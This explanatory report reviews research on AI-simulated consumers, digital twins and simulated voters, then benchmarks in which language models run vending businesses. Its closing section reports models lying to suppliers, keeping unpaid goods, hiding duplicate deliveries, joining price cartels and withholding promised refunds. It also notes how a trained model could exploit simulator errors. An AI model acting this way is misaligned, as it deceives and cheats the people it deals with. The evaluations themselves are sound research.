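If the two human halves had a correlation of 0.80 and the simulated panel had a correlation of 0.72 with people, the result would be 90%. This doesn't mean that 90% of the simulated consumers gave the same answer as the person they represented, or that the panel ranked 90% of the products correctly. With the full panels, the actual correlation was also 0.72. If the averages follow a normal distribution, the chance that two randomly chosen products come out in the same order in both panels is:

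1/2 + arcsin(*r*) / π

For a correlation *r* of 0.72, this is about 76%, where guessing would give 50%.

Scores can exceed 100% because half a survey is a noisy measure of a product's popularity. If the two halves have a correlation of 0.80, a panel that exactly matched every product's true popularity would have a correlation of √0.80, or about 0.89, with either half, and would score 112%.

The next table compares some of the study's variants. The last column applies the formula above.

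| Variant | Similarity of distributions | Correlation of product averages | Share of human reliability | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, number only, text | 0.36 | 0.72 | 89.6% | 76% |
| GPT-4o, number only, image | 0.26 | 0.66 | 81.7% | 73% |
| GPT-4o, similarity rating, text | 0.84 | 0.68 | 82.5% | 74% |
| GPT-4o, similarity rating, image | 0.88 | 0.72 | 90.2% | 76% |
| GPT-4o, similarity rating, text, no demographics | 0.91 | 0.41 | 47.4% | 63% |
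| Gemini, similarity rating, image, no demographics | 0.91 | 0.14 | 15.5% | 55% |

When GPT-4o gave plain numerical ratings, it ranked the products about as well as the best version of semantic similarity rating did, but the distribution of its ratings looked nothing like the human one. Simulated consumers without demographic details produced the most realistic distribution in the table, but the Gemini version ranked products only slightly better than chance.

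A simulated panel can match most of the surveys by returning the same favorable distribution every time, because people liked nearly all the products about equally. The products' average ratings had a standard deviation of only 0.2. GPT-4o came close to doing this when it was given only text and no demographic details. Its ratings averaged 3.9 and varied little between products. A persona seems to make the simulated consumer more critical, for example about the price.

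Demographic details may also have helped because every survey had different participants. If one survey happened to reach poorer people, both they and their simulated counterparts might have given lower ratings, whatever the product. A conventional statistical model given the participants' demographics and each product's category, price tier and source, but not its description, reached 65% of human reliability. Such information doesn't help to choose between two descriptions of one product shown to the same people.

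Maier and colleagues think the method works for personal care products because the models' training data contains a great deal about them, and they don't expect it to work where that data is thin. For example, *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (Tigre and Souto, 2026) cites research in which GPT-3.5 overestimated what people would pay for a projector built into a laptop by about three times. A company can correct a panel with too many young city dwellers by giving their answers less weight, but Tigre and Souto point out that reweighting doesn't correct the answers of simulated customers who overvalue a product.

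### Digital twins of particular people

A digital twin is a simulated version of one real person. Its makers hope that detailed information about people will produce more varied and accurate answers than a demographic profile. The best-known attempt is *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewer talked with 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, and a language model then used each transcript to answer survey questions as that person. An early version of the paper reported that the twins reproduced people's answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did when asked again two weeks later. Simile, a startup based on this research, has since raised $100 million.

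Park and colleagues have since revised the work, adding new simulations by Claude Opus 5.5 and more comparisons. The table gives the share of answers that matched on the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes.

| Source of the prediction | Matching answers |
|---|---|
| The most common answer to each question | 59.3% |
| Twin with demographics only | 60.4% |
| Twin with the interview | 69.4% |
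| Twin with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predicting the most common answer for everybody already reaches 75% of people's own consistency (59.3 / 79.5), so a figure like 85% is less impressive than it sounds. The interviews still help considerably. With both sources of information, the twins closed about two thirds of the gap between the most common answer and the person's own second attempt. They also recovered 57% of the variation that demographic profiles had lost.

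But the interview and survey answers didn't help to predict choices in economic games played for real money. The average error was 0.29 with them and 0.27 with demographics alone, compared with 0.21 when people played again. Buying something is also a choice about money, so this is a bad sign for sales research.

The largest test of twins on consumer and social questions is less encouraging. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) used *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a public dataset of about 2,000 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions on personality, reasoning, spending and other matters. The researchers invited these people back for 19 new studies with 164 measured outcomes, and gave the same tasks to their twins. Accuracy was 1 minus the average distance between a person's answer and their twin's, as a share of the scale's range. For example, a twin that answers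 6 on a scale from 1 to 7 when the person answers 5 scores 0.83.

The twins scored 0.748, compared with 0.746 for simulated people with only demographic details, 0.734 for those with no personal details, and 0.629 for random answers. Correlation is a clearer measure of whether the twins capture differences between people, such as who is keener on a product. The average correlation was 0.20 for the full twins and 0.15 for demographic profiles. The twins' answers varied less than people's in 154 of the 164 outcomes.

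*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) found that most of the variation in people's answers that the twins missed was stable over time, rather than random variation that no simulator could predict. It used questions that the *Twin-2K-500* participants had answered twice, and measured the difference between each answer and the average answer to that question. About 61% of the variation in these differences was stable, but the twins' predictions accounted for only 5%.

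In all four datasets that Ahn and colleagues examined, predicting the average human answer for everyone was more accurate than using the simulated individuals' answers. A company with a new product doesn't have that average, so the comparison slightly understates how useful the simulations are in practice. But it shows that high accuracy can come entirely from knowing what people in general think.

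In Peng and colleagues' studies, fine-tuning raised the typical spread of the twins' answers from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but the fine-tuned twins captured less than half as much of what made each person's answers to particular questions distinctive. A company that checked only the spread would miss this loss.

Twins could still be useful if they reduced the number of people a company needs to survey. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) found little sign of this in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* Combining twins with a small human sample can correct the twins' average error, but it often failed to make the estimates reliably more precise, because the twins' answers gave so little information about which people differed from the average.

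### Simulated shoppers and recorded sessions

Surveys and economic games differ from shopping. In *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (2025), Lu, Huang and colleagues, several of whom worked at Amazon, used 31,865 shopping sessions from Amazon's site. At each step, the researchers gave a language model the current page and the shopper's previous actions, and the model predicted the next action, such as searching, clicking on a particular product or leaving the site.

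DeepSeek-R1, the best model that relied on a prompt alone, correctly predicted 11.9% of shoppers' actions. A small Qwen model fine-tuned on real sessions, with invented reasons added for each click, predicted 17.3%. The test is strict because a page may have dozens of links, and a shopper could sensibly click on several of them. But it is easier than a full simulation in one respect, because the model always continued from the real person's actions, so its earlier mistakes couldn't add up. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

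The models also scored low at predicting whether a session would end in a purchase, which should be easier. Lu and colleagues used the F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most of the purchases with few false alarms. DeepSeek-R1 scored 20% and the fine-tuned model 34%. About 14% of the sessions ended in a purchase, so if the test sessions were typical, always predicting a purchase would have scored about 24%.

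A smaller study seems to contradict this. In Sun, Lu and colleagues' *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025), 40 people shopped with Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, and their digital twins repeated the tasks. The twins' decisions on whether to buy matched people's with an F1 score of 0.9. But the participants had been given shopping tasks, which probably made a purchase much more likely than in an ordinary visit. Only about 2% of the twins chose the same product as their human counterpart, and the twins' sequences of actions had little in common with people's.

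A seller might therefore be able to use twins to find out whether people will buy something during a set task, but probably not which product they will buy or what makes an ordinary visitor leave.

### Redesigned shops and A/B tests

Online shops usually run A/B tests on real customers to find out which of two designs sells more. A simulation could be useful for this even if it mispredicts individual customers' clicks, because those errors may cancel out. *AgentA/B* (2025) describes a system that runs such tests with simulated shoppers and reports agreement with human results in a case study on Amazon's site. A single case study can't show how often the simulation would pick the design that sells more.

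*SimGym* (Castelo, Zanjani Foumani and colleagues, 2026) tested simulated shoppers on 20 cases in which an online shop had changed its theme, the template that controls a site's design, and customers had then begun adding products to their carts more often or less often. For each shop, 600 simulated shoppers visited the old and new designs in a web browser. Their goals and personalities came from records of how the shop's own customers had behaved. The researchers all worked at Shopify, which hosts online shops and would benefit from offering such a tool.

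| Version of the simulated shoppers | Correct direction of change | Correlation with the size of the real change |
|---|---|---|
| Full version | 69% | 0.64 |
| Personas from similar shops | 62% | 0.27 |
| Shopping goal but no persona | 52% | 0.27 |
| No memory of earlier pages | 55% | 0.29 |

Using a shop's own records plausibly improves the results, because a hardware shop and a luxury boutique have different customers. But 69% of 20 shops is about 14, and coin flips would get at least 14 right about 6% of the time. The versions' scores differ by a few shops.

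The comparison with reality is also weaker than an A/B test. Castelo and colleagues compared customers before and after each change, so a holiday or a new advertising campaign could have affected the result. They removed shops with obvious disturbances and checked the rest statistically, but only random assignment reliably rules out such effects. They also left out changes that made no measurable difference and changes that couldn't be detected by the simulated shoppers, who read a text outline of each page without images. A shop owner considering a new design doesn't know in advance whether it belongs to either group.

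Simulated consumers may not respond as people do even when the model can see images. Tsai and Lai (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Perceiving*, repeated six well-known marketing experiments on logos and colours with two small OpenAI models, each with two input formats. The models could describe the visual differences correctly, but no combination of model and format reproduced more than two of the six human effects. In one case, the simulated consumers judged a product with an angular logo to be more comfortable than the same product with a round one, the opposite of what people had judged.

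Simulations have a better record with text. Tsai and Lai cite research in which a language model predicted the results of 70 survey experiments about as accurately as the pooled predictions of human forecasters.

### What a sales-writing model would learn

Training a model to write sales pitches requires a panel that ranks pitches for the same product correctly, even if its average ratings are too high or too low. The 57 surveys don't test this because each one describes a different product.

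Two pitches for the same shampoo probably differ less in appeal than a shampoo and a whitening pen do, which makes them harder to rank. The next table shows how much this could matter. It starts from the surveys' correlation of 0.72 and assumes that the simulator's errors stay the same size and that the human averages are exact.

| Variation in appeal, compared with the 57 products | Correlation with people | Pairs in the right order |
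|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.72 | 76% |
| Half as much | 0.46 | 65% |
| A quarter as much | 0.25 | 58% |

These figures may be too pessimistic, because some errors would cancel. A simulator that overrates shampoo in general overrates both pitches equally. But errors about wording would remain, and a model can learn to exploit those in training. If the wrong choices in the last row (42%) were random, the model could still learn from thousands of comparisons, but if they all favoured pitches that mention natural ingredients, it would learn to mention such ingredients.

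Semantic similarity rating would have a clear advantage as a reward because written reactions can reflect a small difference between two pitches. A panel that answers 3 to almost everything produces many ties, which give the model nothing to learn from. However, some of the small differences may come from the embedding model or the reference statements rather than from anything a customer would notice.

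Peng and colleagues found that twins tended to know more than people did, reason more carefully and view technology more favourably. The twins also failed to reproduce the compromise effect, in which people become more likely to choose a middle option when a more extreme one appears beside it. A model trained on the twins would probably learn to write for well-informed buyers who compare specifications, and would have little incentive to learn how real shoppers react to the way a choice is presented.

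The lack of variety would matter most to a company that wants different pitches for different customers. If a third of real buyers care mainly about a shampoo's smell but nearly all the twins care about its ingredients, pitches about smell will always lose, and the model will stop writing them. Better personal information helps only partly. In *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness* (2026), twins predicted a person's exact rating of a message a little over 40% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for models without personal information. The best systems got the general direction of the rating right in 62% to 72% of cases, depending on the question.

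None of these consumer studies trained a model on its panel and then tested the model's messages on people, as El and Zou did with 925 human choices. A company could at least check the panel's ranking of messages before it starts training. It could use pairs of messages for the same product where it already knows which did better, either from past A/B tests or from click records like those used in a later experiment on Facebook. With 100 pairs, the panel's success rate would have a standard error of about five percentage points, small enough to distinguish a panel that is right 65% of the time from one that is guessing.

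## Simulated voters in polls and elections

Elections test simulated people better than most consumer research does, because the results are public within days. They have produced a good deal of evidence on how well language models predict opinions. There is less evidence on how well models predict the effect of a speech or advertisement on votes, which a campaign would need to know before training a model on simulated voters.

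### The first simulated voters

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2023), in *Out of One, Many*, turned thousands of Americans' answers to the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, into short first-person descriptions. The answers included each person's party and political views, and each description ended with an unfinished sentence about whom the person had voted for. GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, completed the sentences, and its completions matched about 90% of people's reported votes.

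That figure depends heavily on voters who are easy to predict. Suppose 85% of voters clearly favour one party or the other, and a simulator gets 95% of them right but guesses at random for the remaining 15% of voters. It would still match about 88% of all votes (0.85 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.5). GPT-3 did do poorly with independents.

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) compared models' answers to opinion questions with those of many American groups. Some models trained on human feedback leaned left, and the models reflected the views of people over 65 and widowed people especially poorly. Telling a model which group to represent did not solve the problem.

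Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, had ChatGPT rate, as different personas, how warmly they felt towards 11 social and political groups. The average ratings were close to those in the American National Election Studies (ANES), but they varied too little. The ratings also often failed to match how people's characteristics relate to their feelings, for example how much warmer churchgoers feel towards conservatives than other people do. About half of these estimated relationships differed significantly from the human ones, and about a third of these had the opposite sign. The same prompt also gave different results over three months.

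These results are from old models, and at least the last problem may have become smaller since. *Consistently Wrong* (2026), a post on the research blog CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, describes a study that repeated a survey on plant-based meat in three weekly waves, with people and with respondents simulated by ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. The simulated samples could reproduce their own earlier results surprisingly well but reproduced people's answers less well, so stable results are weak evidence of accuracy.

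### Fourteen Senate races

Most tests of simulated voters use past elections. The model has probably read the results and many articles about who voted for whom, so a good score may come from memory. The survey company Verasight avoided this problem in 2026 by finalizing its forecasts for 14 competitive US Senate races five weeks before the election. It reported the results in *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*

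Verasight started with a post-stratification frame, a table that divides the population into narrow types of people, called cells, and estimates how many people are in each. One hypothetical cell is women in Ohio aged 45 to 54 who have a degree and voted for Donald Trump in 2024. The table had 21 million cells. The company adjusted it to match the 2024 election results and national figures for party identification in 2026, then drew 1,000 personas for each state.

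OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol estimated how likely each persona was to vote for each candidate. If *d*ᵢ and *r*ᵢ are the probabilities that persona *i* votes for the Democrat and the Republican, the simplest forecast from such numbers is:

margin = 100 × (Σ *d*ᵢ − Σ *r*ᵢ) / (Σ *d*ᵢ + Σ *r*ᵢ)

The two-party margin is the Democrat's lead as a percentage of the votes for the two main candidates. Calculating it from each persona's vote probabilities keeps some of the model's uncertainty. If every persona had a 55% chance of voting for the Democrat, counting only the more likely choice would give the Democrat all the votes.

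The table compares the forecasts with polling averages from the same day. The root-mean-square error measures the typical size of a miss, with extra weight on large misses. The last row can be calculated from the first two, because the square of the root-mean-square error equals the square of the average lean plus the square of the remaining error.

| | Simulated voters | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
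| Root-mean-square error in the margin | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners predicted, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |
| Error remaining without the average lean | 6.0 points | 5.1 points |

The simulated voters did worse than the polls on every measure, but about half of the difference in error disappears when the average lean is removed from both forecasts. Some of that lean may have come from voters moving towards the Democrats in the last five weeks, which would have made any earlier forecast too Republican. This can't explain why the simulated voters leaned 1.9 points more Republican than the polls did. They may have done so because the frame reproduced the electorate of 2024, when Trump won.

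A forecaster could not have subtracted the lean, because nobody knew its size or direction in advance. Given the earlier finding that some models lean left, a forecaster might well have shifted the results towards the Republicans and made them less accurate.

Drawing more personas would not have helped much either. In a random poll of 1,000 people, the standard error of the margin is only about 3 points, so most of the 8.3-point error must have come from the frame, the model's judgement or changes during the campaign.

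### How much one election can show

Fourteen races are too few to establish that polls are better. The two methods differ by only one race in how many winners they predicted correctly. If two equally accurate methods made unrelated errors in 14 unrelated races, a gap as large as the one between 8.3 and 6.4 points would appear about a third of the time. Comparing the errors race by race could give a clearer answer, because the candidates and late surprises were the same for both methods.

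But the races were related. If something moves voters throughout the country, a forecast that misses it will be wrong in the same direction almost everywhere. If the average lean is treated as a single chance error shared by all the races, it accounts for 47% of the simulated voters' squared error. As a rough estimate from the formula for correlated judges, 14 races whose errors have a correlation of 0.47 provide about as much information as two independent races. A second election year would therefore be much more informative than another 14 races in the same year.

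Polls by separate companies also shared errors. *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath* (Stevenson, 2026) compared five organisations' final polls in six Senate races rated as toss-ups, all of which the Democrats won. Every miss of more than 5 points understated the Democrats. The average miss ranged from 2.10 points for the New York Times and Siena to 7.15 for Emerson, which polled four of the six races.

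The best final polls were much closer to the results than the averages from five weeks earlier, although Stevenson covered fewer races and used a measure of error that gives less weight to large misses. A campaign in late October can commission a new poll, but rerunning the simulation would help only if the model had received information about what had changed.

Verasight compared its forecasts with preliminary returns from 5 November, two days after the election, so later counts could change both error figures. Both methods overestimated Republican support, and any further gain for the Democrats would on average have increased that overestimate.

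Because the forecasts were fixed in advance, GPT-6 could not have remembered the results, but it could have known a state's voting history or repeated some of what earlier polls had found. The 2024 results in the frame also contain a lot of information about how a state will vote, so the 8.3-point error doesn't show how much the language model itself contributed.

Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it would lose business if simulated voters replaced them. The shampoo study had the opposite conflict of interest, since its authors stood to gain from simulated consumers. But Verasight chose a task that should suit the method, because elections receive enormous coverage and party strongly predicts votes, and it used a recent model and a detailed frame. At the least, the result gives a campaign no reason to replace freely available polling averages with simulated voters.

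The company also collected simulated answers to questions from the 2026 Cooperative Election Study, a large academic survey that had not yet been published. Those answers will provide another test against results the model can't have memorized, covering opinions as well as votes.

### Correct totals from wrong groups

Verasight's simulated voters generally got the direction of differences between groups right, and their group estimates had a correlation of 0.79 with those of the CNN Voter Poll. But the differences were too small, and the errors were largest for young people, independents and people who had not voted in 2024.

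As in the customer-service tests, errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the total. This happened in Verasight's first study, which gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of 1,500 real respondents. According to the company's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, the overall results on frequently asked political questions were within 4 points of the human ones, but the average error within groups was about 10 points and could reach 30 for the smallest groups.

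Familiar questions are also much easier than new ones. According to Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, models may have learned a lot about heavily polled subjects but do badly on novel questions. Pollsters have published thousands of results on what Americans think of Trump, so a model can give a good estimate without simulating any persona's reasoning. A question about a proposal from last week's news is a better test, and a campaign is more likely to need the answer.

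Newer models and additional data have not reliably made simulated polls more accurate. For its *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, Verasight switched to GPT-5, let it reason before answering, and added each person's voting record and a related attitude. Accuracy sometimes fell, and one estimate of attitudes to immigration was wrong by 11.3 points.

### Why Pew found the opposite error

In September 2026, the Pew Research Center, a nonprofit that runs its own surveys, published an experiment in which digital twins answered its questions. Smith and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* that the twins estimated public opinion poorly. Errors were especially common for Republicans and Black adults, and the results depended on which AI model generated the twins' answers.

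The chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* reports that the twins tended to exaggerate differences between groups and made some answers look nearly universal. The second error is serious in politics. If 80% of people support a policy but a simulation shows 99%, a campaign would conclude that there are almost no opponents to persuade or worry about.

In the Senate test, by contrast, the differences between groups were too small. The way researchers turn a model's estimates into answers could produce either error. In an invented example, a model gives every persona in group A a 55% chance of saying yes and every persona in group B a 45% chance.

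| Source of the answers | Group A says yes | Group B says yes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Model, average of the probabilities | 55% | 45% | 10 points |
| Model, likelier answer for each persona | 100% | 0% | 100 points |

The same model understates the difference in one case and greatly exaggerates it in the other. Averaging probabilities, as Verasight did, can make groups look too similar if the model is uncertain. Asking for a single answer pushes every persona towards its group's typical answer, which also makes some answers nearly universal. This would fit Pew's findings, but so would a model that is overconfident about what each group believes.

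*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada, on seven topics including health, crime, politics and education. The models understated the differences between groups on some topics and exaggerated them on others, and they rarely identified which groups differed most. On some questions they erased differences in people's experiences, such as access to services, while exaggerating other differences by education, sex and race. The models also disagreed with one another about the same groups.

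So both results can be right, and no single correction will work for every question. Increasing the differences by a fixed amount would have improved the Senate forecasts for groups but worsened Pew's.

Ratto also found that the models' answers for particular groups were less accurate than assigning every group the survey's average answer. The models did worse for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. A campaign that wants a different message for each group needs to know how the groups' answers differ, and these simulations get that wrong. The campaign might do better to assume that every group would give the average answer, but only if a survey has already measured that average.

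### Polls that mix people and programs

Simulated respondents have already appeared in news about public opinion. *AI polls are fake polls*, an article on the statistician Nate Silver's website, describes an Axios report that a majority of people trust their doctors and nurses. The finding came from Aaru, a company that simulates populations, and Axios did not mention that the "people" were language models. The article also describes a poll in which the Public Sentiment Institute added 114 AI agents to 373 real respondents.

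The agents made up 23% of that combined sample, so if their answers were wrong by 10 points on average, they would move the result by 2.3 points. Including them would also make the poll look more precise than it was. The usual margin of error falls from about 5.1 points for 373 people to 4.4 for 487, but the 114 agents don't add information about public opinion the way 114 more people would.

A better way to combine the two is to use a human sample to correct the answers of a much larger set of digital twins, though Wang and colleagues found that this often adds little precision. With the best weighting, and if the larger set represents the population well, *n* respondents become worth:

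effective sample size = *n* / (1 − *r*²)

Here *r* is the correlation between a person's answer and their twin's. Peng and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.20 on consumer and social questions, which would make a survey of 1,000 people only as precise as one of about 1,042. A correlation of 0.8 would make it as precise as one of nearly 2,800. Twins might reach 0.8 when predicting votes, because party and past votes are such good predictors. But pollsters already use party and past votes to weight surveys, so the language model would add less than the formula suggests.

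The human surveys that simulations are compared with can also contain answers from bots. Anyone can sign up for an opt-in survey, and the Pew Research Center explains that a fraudster with five AI bots, each taking 200 surveys a day at a dollar each, could hypothetically earn $30,000 a month. Pew recruits its own panel by random sampling, gives each member one account and sends them fewer than two surveys a month on average. If bots have answered an opt-in survey, a simulation that matches its results, or was fitted to them, may partly be matching the output of other language models.

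### Predicting an opinion and predicting an effect

A poll measures what people think now, but a campaign choosing between speeches needs to know how much each speech would change that. This distinction matters because some errors cancel when one measurement is subtracted from another. In an invented example, a speech raises a candidate's support among real voters by two points.

| | Support without the speech | Support after the speech | Effect |
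|---|---|---|---|
| Real voters | 48% | 50% | +2 points |
| Simulator A | 42% | 44% | +2 points |
| Simulator B | 48% | 48% | 0 points |

Simulator A could help to choose a speech even though it would estimate support poorly, whereas Simulator B estimates support correctly but is useless for choosing a speech. The Senate test and Pew's experiment measured opinions and votes, so neither can show whether simulated voters react correctly to a message.

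The best-known evidence on how well simulations predict the effects of texts on people's answers is a 2024 paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. It used 70 American survey experiments in which researchers had randomly assigned participants to read different texts and compared their answers. GPT-4 simulated how Americans would respond to each text, and its predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones. The correlation was no lower for unpublished studies, which could not have been in its training data.

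This result is much more encouraging than the polling results, and memory can't easily explain it. But the 70 experiments covered many subjects, and some treatments have larger effects than others, so a model can get a high correlation by recognising which kinds of treatment work, even if it can't tell which of two similar speeches is better.

A correlation of 0.85 puts about 82% of randomly chosen pairs in the right order, by the formula used for the product surveys. If the effects of a campaign's drafts varied only a quarter as much as those of the treatments in those experiments, the correlation would fall to about 0.37, and the simulator would order only 62% of pairs correctly. Consistent with this, Hewitt and colleagues found that GPT-4's predictions were less accurate in a set of larger studies that each compared many treatments for the same goal.

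Peng and colleagues' review of earlier research notes that language models also tend to overestimate the size of experimental effects. Doubling every effect would not change the ranking of speeches, but exaggerating some effects more than others could. A simulated voter who reads every word may respond strongly to a detailed argument that a real voter would skip, and a model trained on those responses would then produce more detailed arguments.

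The voters a campaign most wants to persuade are probably the hardest to simulate. GPT-3 had trouble simulating independents, and they were still among the groups GPT-6 simulated worst, along with young people and those who had not voted in 2024. A simulator can predict that a loyal Republican will vote Republican after either speech, which raises its accuracy in a poll but doesn't help a campaign choose between the speeches.

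### Simulated focus groups in a campaign

A campaign can more safely use simulated voters to shorten a long list of drafts than to choose the final one. The best of 50 drafts is on average about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean. If the simulator's scores correlate at 0.37 with the drafts' real effects, its top-scoring draft will on average be about 0.8 standard deviations better than a typical one (0.37 × 2.25). That is a useful gain for an hour's work, even though the simulator orders only 62% of pairs correctly. The campaign could then test the top five drafts on people.

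Simulated voters are also available at night and don't leak drafts to an opponent. A small campaign that can't afford a focus group can use them when it might otherwise rely on its staff's opinions. They might point out an obvious problem, such as a confusing sentence, which the staff can check for themselves without trusting the simulation's percentages.

People who work in the field tend to accept some use of this kind. In *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters*, published in the trade magazine *Campaigns & Elections*, Greenwood (2026) accepts that simulated respondents may give some useful predictions but stresses that they are fundamentally different from people. Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can't replace human measurement, finds Prolific study* reports a similar conclusion from a study of 996 Americans who answered political and consumer questions. The researchers built simulated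 respondents using either no personal details, demographics alone, or demographics plus interview transcripts. They recommended simulation for exploring ideas and getting a rough sense of direction, but not for measuring opinion. Prolific recruits people for surveys, so, like Verasight, it has a commercial interest in that advice.

Simulated voters have drawbacks besides inaccurate percentages. Campaigns hold focus groups partly to hear things they didn't expect, such as a local grievance or a strange interpretation of a slogan. A language model can also produce unexpected comments, but the campaign has no way of knowing whether any real voter shares them. The model is likely to be least reliable about new events, for the same reason that Verasight's twins did badly on newer questions.

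Simulated focus groups are also so cheap that a campaign may rely on them for more than a rough first check. If a campaign tests 50 drafts, a person can read the winner and notice that it is odd or untrue. Once there are thousands of drafts and repeated training, nobody can read them all, and simulator exploitation becomes more likely. Testing the finalists on people would catch a message that people dislike, but not necessarily a false one.

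### From simulated votes to real ones

No published study appears to have tested whether a model trained on simulated voters can persuade real ones. El and Zou trained models to write campaign speeches for simulated voters, but their test with people covered only sales pitches. Hackenburg and colleagues tested persuasion on tens of thousands of real people, but they trained their reward model on human conversations.

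El and Zou's reward was also some distance from an effect on votes, because a voter can prefer one of a candidate's speeches to another and still vote for the opponent. A closer reward would compare the candidate's support among voters who had read the speech with support among similar voters who had not:

reward = average support after the speech − average support without it

This would bring in the simulator's errors about effects, but it would at least reward the model for what the campaign wants.

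Checking the result on people would be expensive, because the difference between two competent speeches is probably small. Suppose half of voters support the candidate and one speech raises support by one percentage point more than the other. An experiment that asks each person once would need about 39,000 people per speech to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual significance level. For a three-point difference, it would need about 4,400. Asking people whom they support both before and after reading would reduce these numbers considerably, and so would comparing many speeches from the trained model with many from the untrained one. Researchers can run studies of this size (the British persuasion experiments had nearly 77,000 participants), but few campaigns could afford one for each new version of a model.

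## Simulated shops, a real shop, and customers that are AI agents

The customers of a simulated shop can be much simple than simulated voters because a model that sets prices and orders stock only needs sales figures, whereas a simulated voter has to read a speech before reacting to it. The company Andon Labs built such a shop, *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), to test whether a language model could run a small business for months without losing track of it. Each model started with $500 and a vending machine that cost $2 a day to operate. The model emailed wholesalers, whose replies GPT-4o wrote, and instructed a helper program to fill the machine, set prices and collect cash. A run ended early if the model couldn't pay the daily fee for ten days in a row.

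### One day's sales

No language model plays the customers. GPT-4o supplies three numbers for each product when it first goes on sale: how many units the machine would normally sell in a day, a reference price, and the price elasticity, which measures how strongly sales fall as the price rises. An equation does the rest. With *e* for the elasticity, a simple version is:

sales = normal sales × (1 − *e* × (price − reference price) / reference price) × season × variety + noise

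Here "season" combines the day of the week, the month and the weather. The variety factor raises sales if the machine offers a good range of products, but can cut them by up to half if it offers too many. The next table shows the calculation for an invented Saturday in June, when the model sells cans of cola at $2.50. The reference price is $2.00 and the elasticity is 1.5.

| Step | Effect | Cans |
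|---|---|---|
| Normal sales | | 8.0 |
| Price 25% above the reference | × 0.625 | 5.0 |
| Sunny Saturday in June | × 1.5 | 7.5 |
| Slightly too many products | × 0.9 | 6.75 |
| Random noise | + 0.6 | 7.35 |
| Rounding | | 7 |
| Only six cans in the machine | | 6 |

If a can of cola costs the model $1.00, the most profitable price is about $2.17, and a careful model can get close to it by trying a few prices. But the $2.17 figure depends on GPT-4o's guess about how people react to the price of cola.

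A simulator fitted to sales records still needs some guesses. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) used six months of sales from 99 real vending machines to build a simulated network of 20. The paper tested the simulator's sales equation on eight weeks of sales not used to fit it. Predicted total sales were within 0.7% of the real figure, but weekly predictions for single machines were off by 47% on average, weighted by sales. Using each machine's recent average as the prediction gave an error of 56%.

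The test assumed that every product sold at its reference price, so it couldn't check how customers respond to price changes. The researchers chose those responses themselves, so that a 10% price rise makes a product 20% to 28% less attractive. An agent that learns to set prices in *AutoVend* therefore learns the researchers' assumptions, although what it learns about which snacks are popular comes from real customers. Four of the five language models the researchers tested made less money than a simple rule-based program for managing stock.

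### A year in business

In the first version of Vending-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average net worth, $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But results varied widely between runs. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated deliveries as received before they had arrived, decided to close the business, and tried to contact the FBI when a $2 fee kept appearing.

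The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, lasts a simulated year. Suppliers may overcharge, deliver late or go out of business, and unhappy customers can demand refunds. The prompt tells the model that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance". In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026), GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 made more money than their predecessors, while Claude Opus 5.5 made less than Claude Opus 5. Four of the five models in the next table misbehaved.

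| Model | Average final balance | Conduct that Andon Labs reports |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six games against other models |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate deliveries, refused most refunds |
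| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected cartels |

Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. For example, Opus 5.5 told a second supplier that it paid $1.00 for a soda, when it was paying $1.35 and its first supplier had refused to lower the price to $1.00. The second supplier matched the invented price.

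Lying can increase earnings in this simulation, but GPT-6 Astra earned the most of these five models without lying. All five were told to make money, so that instruction doesn't fully explain the misconduct.

The way the simulation models customers may explain some of it. Claude Opus 4.6 promised a refund for an expired Snickers bar, then withheld it on the reasoning that "every dollar matters", according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. Opus 5 paid only $8.54 in refunds across six competitive games, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Andon Labs lists price, weather and season among the factors that affect sales, but not how the shop has treated customers. If a cheated customer is as likely as anyone else to come back, a refund only loses money. A real shop with regular customers might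 earn more by paying refunds.

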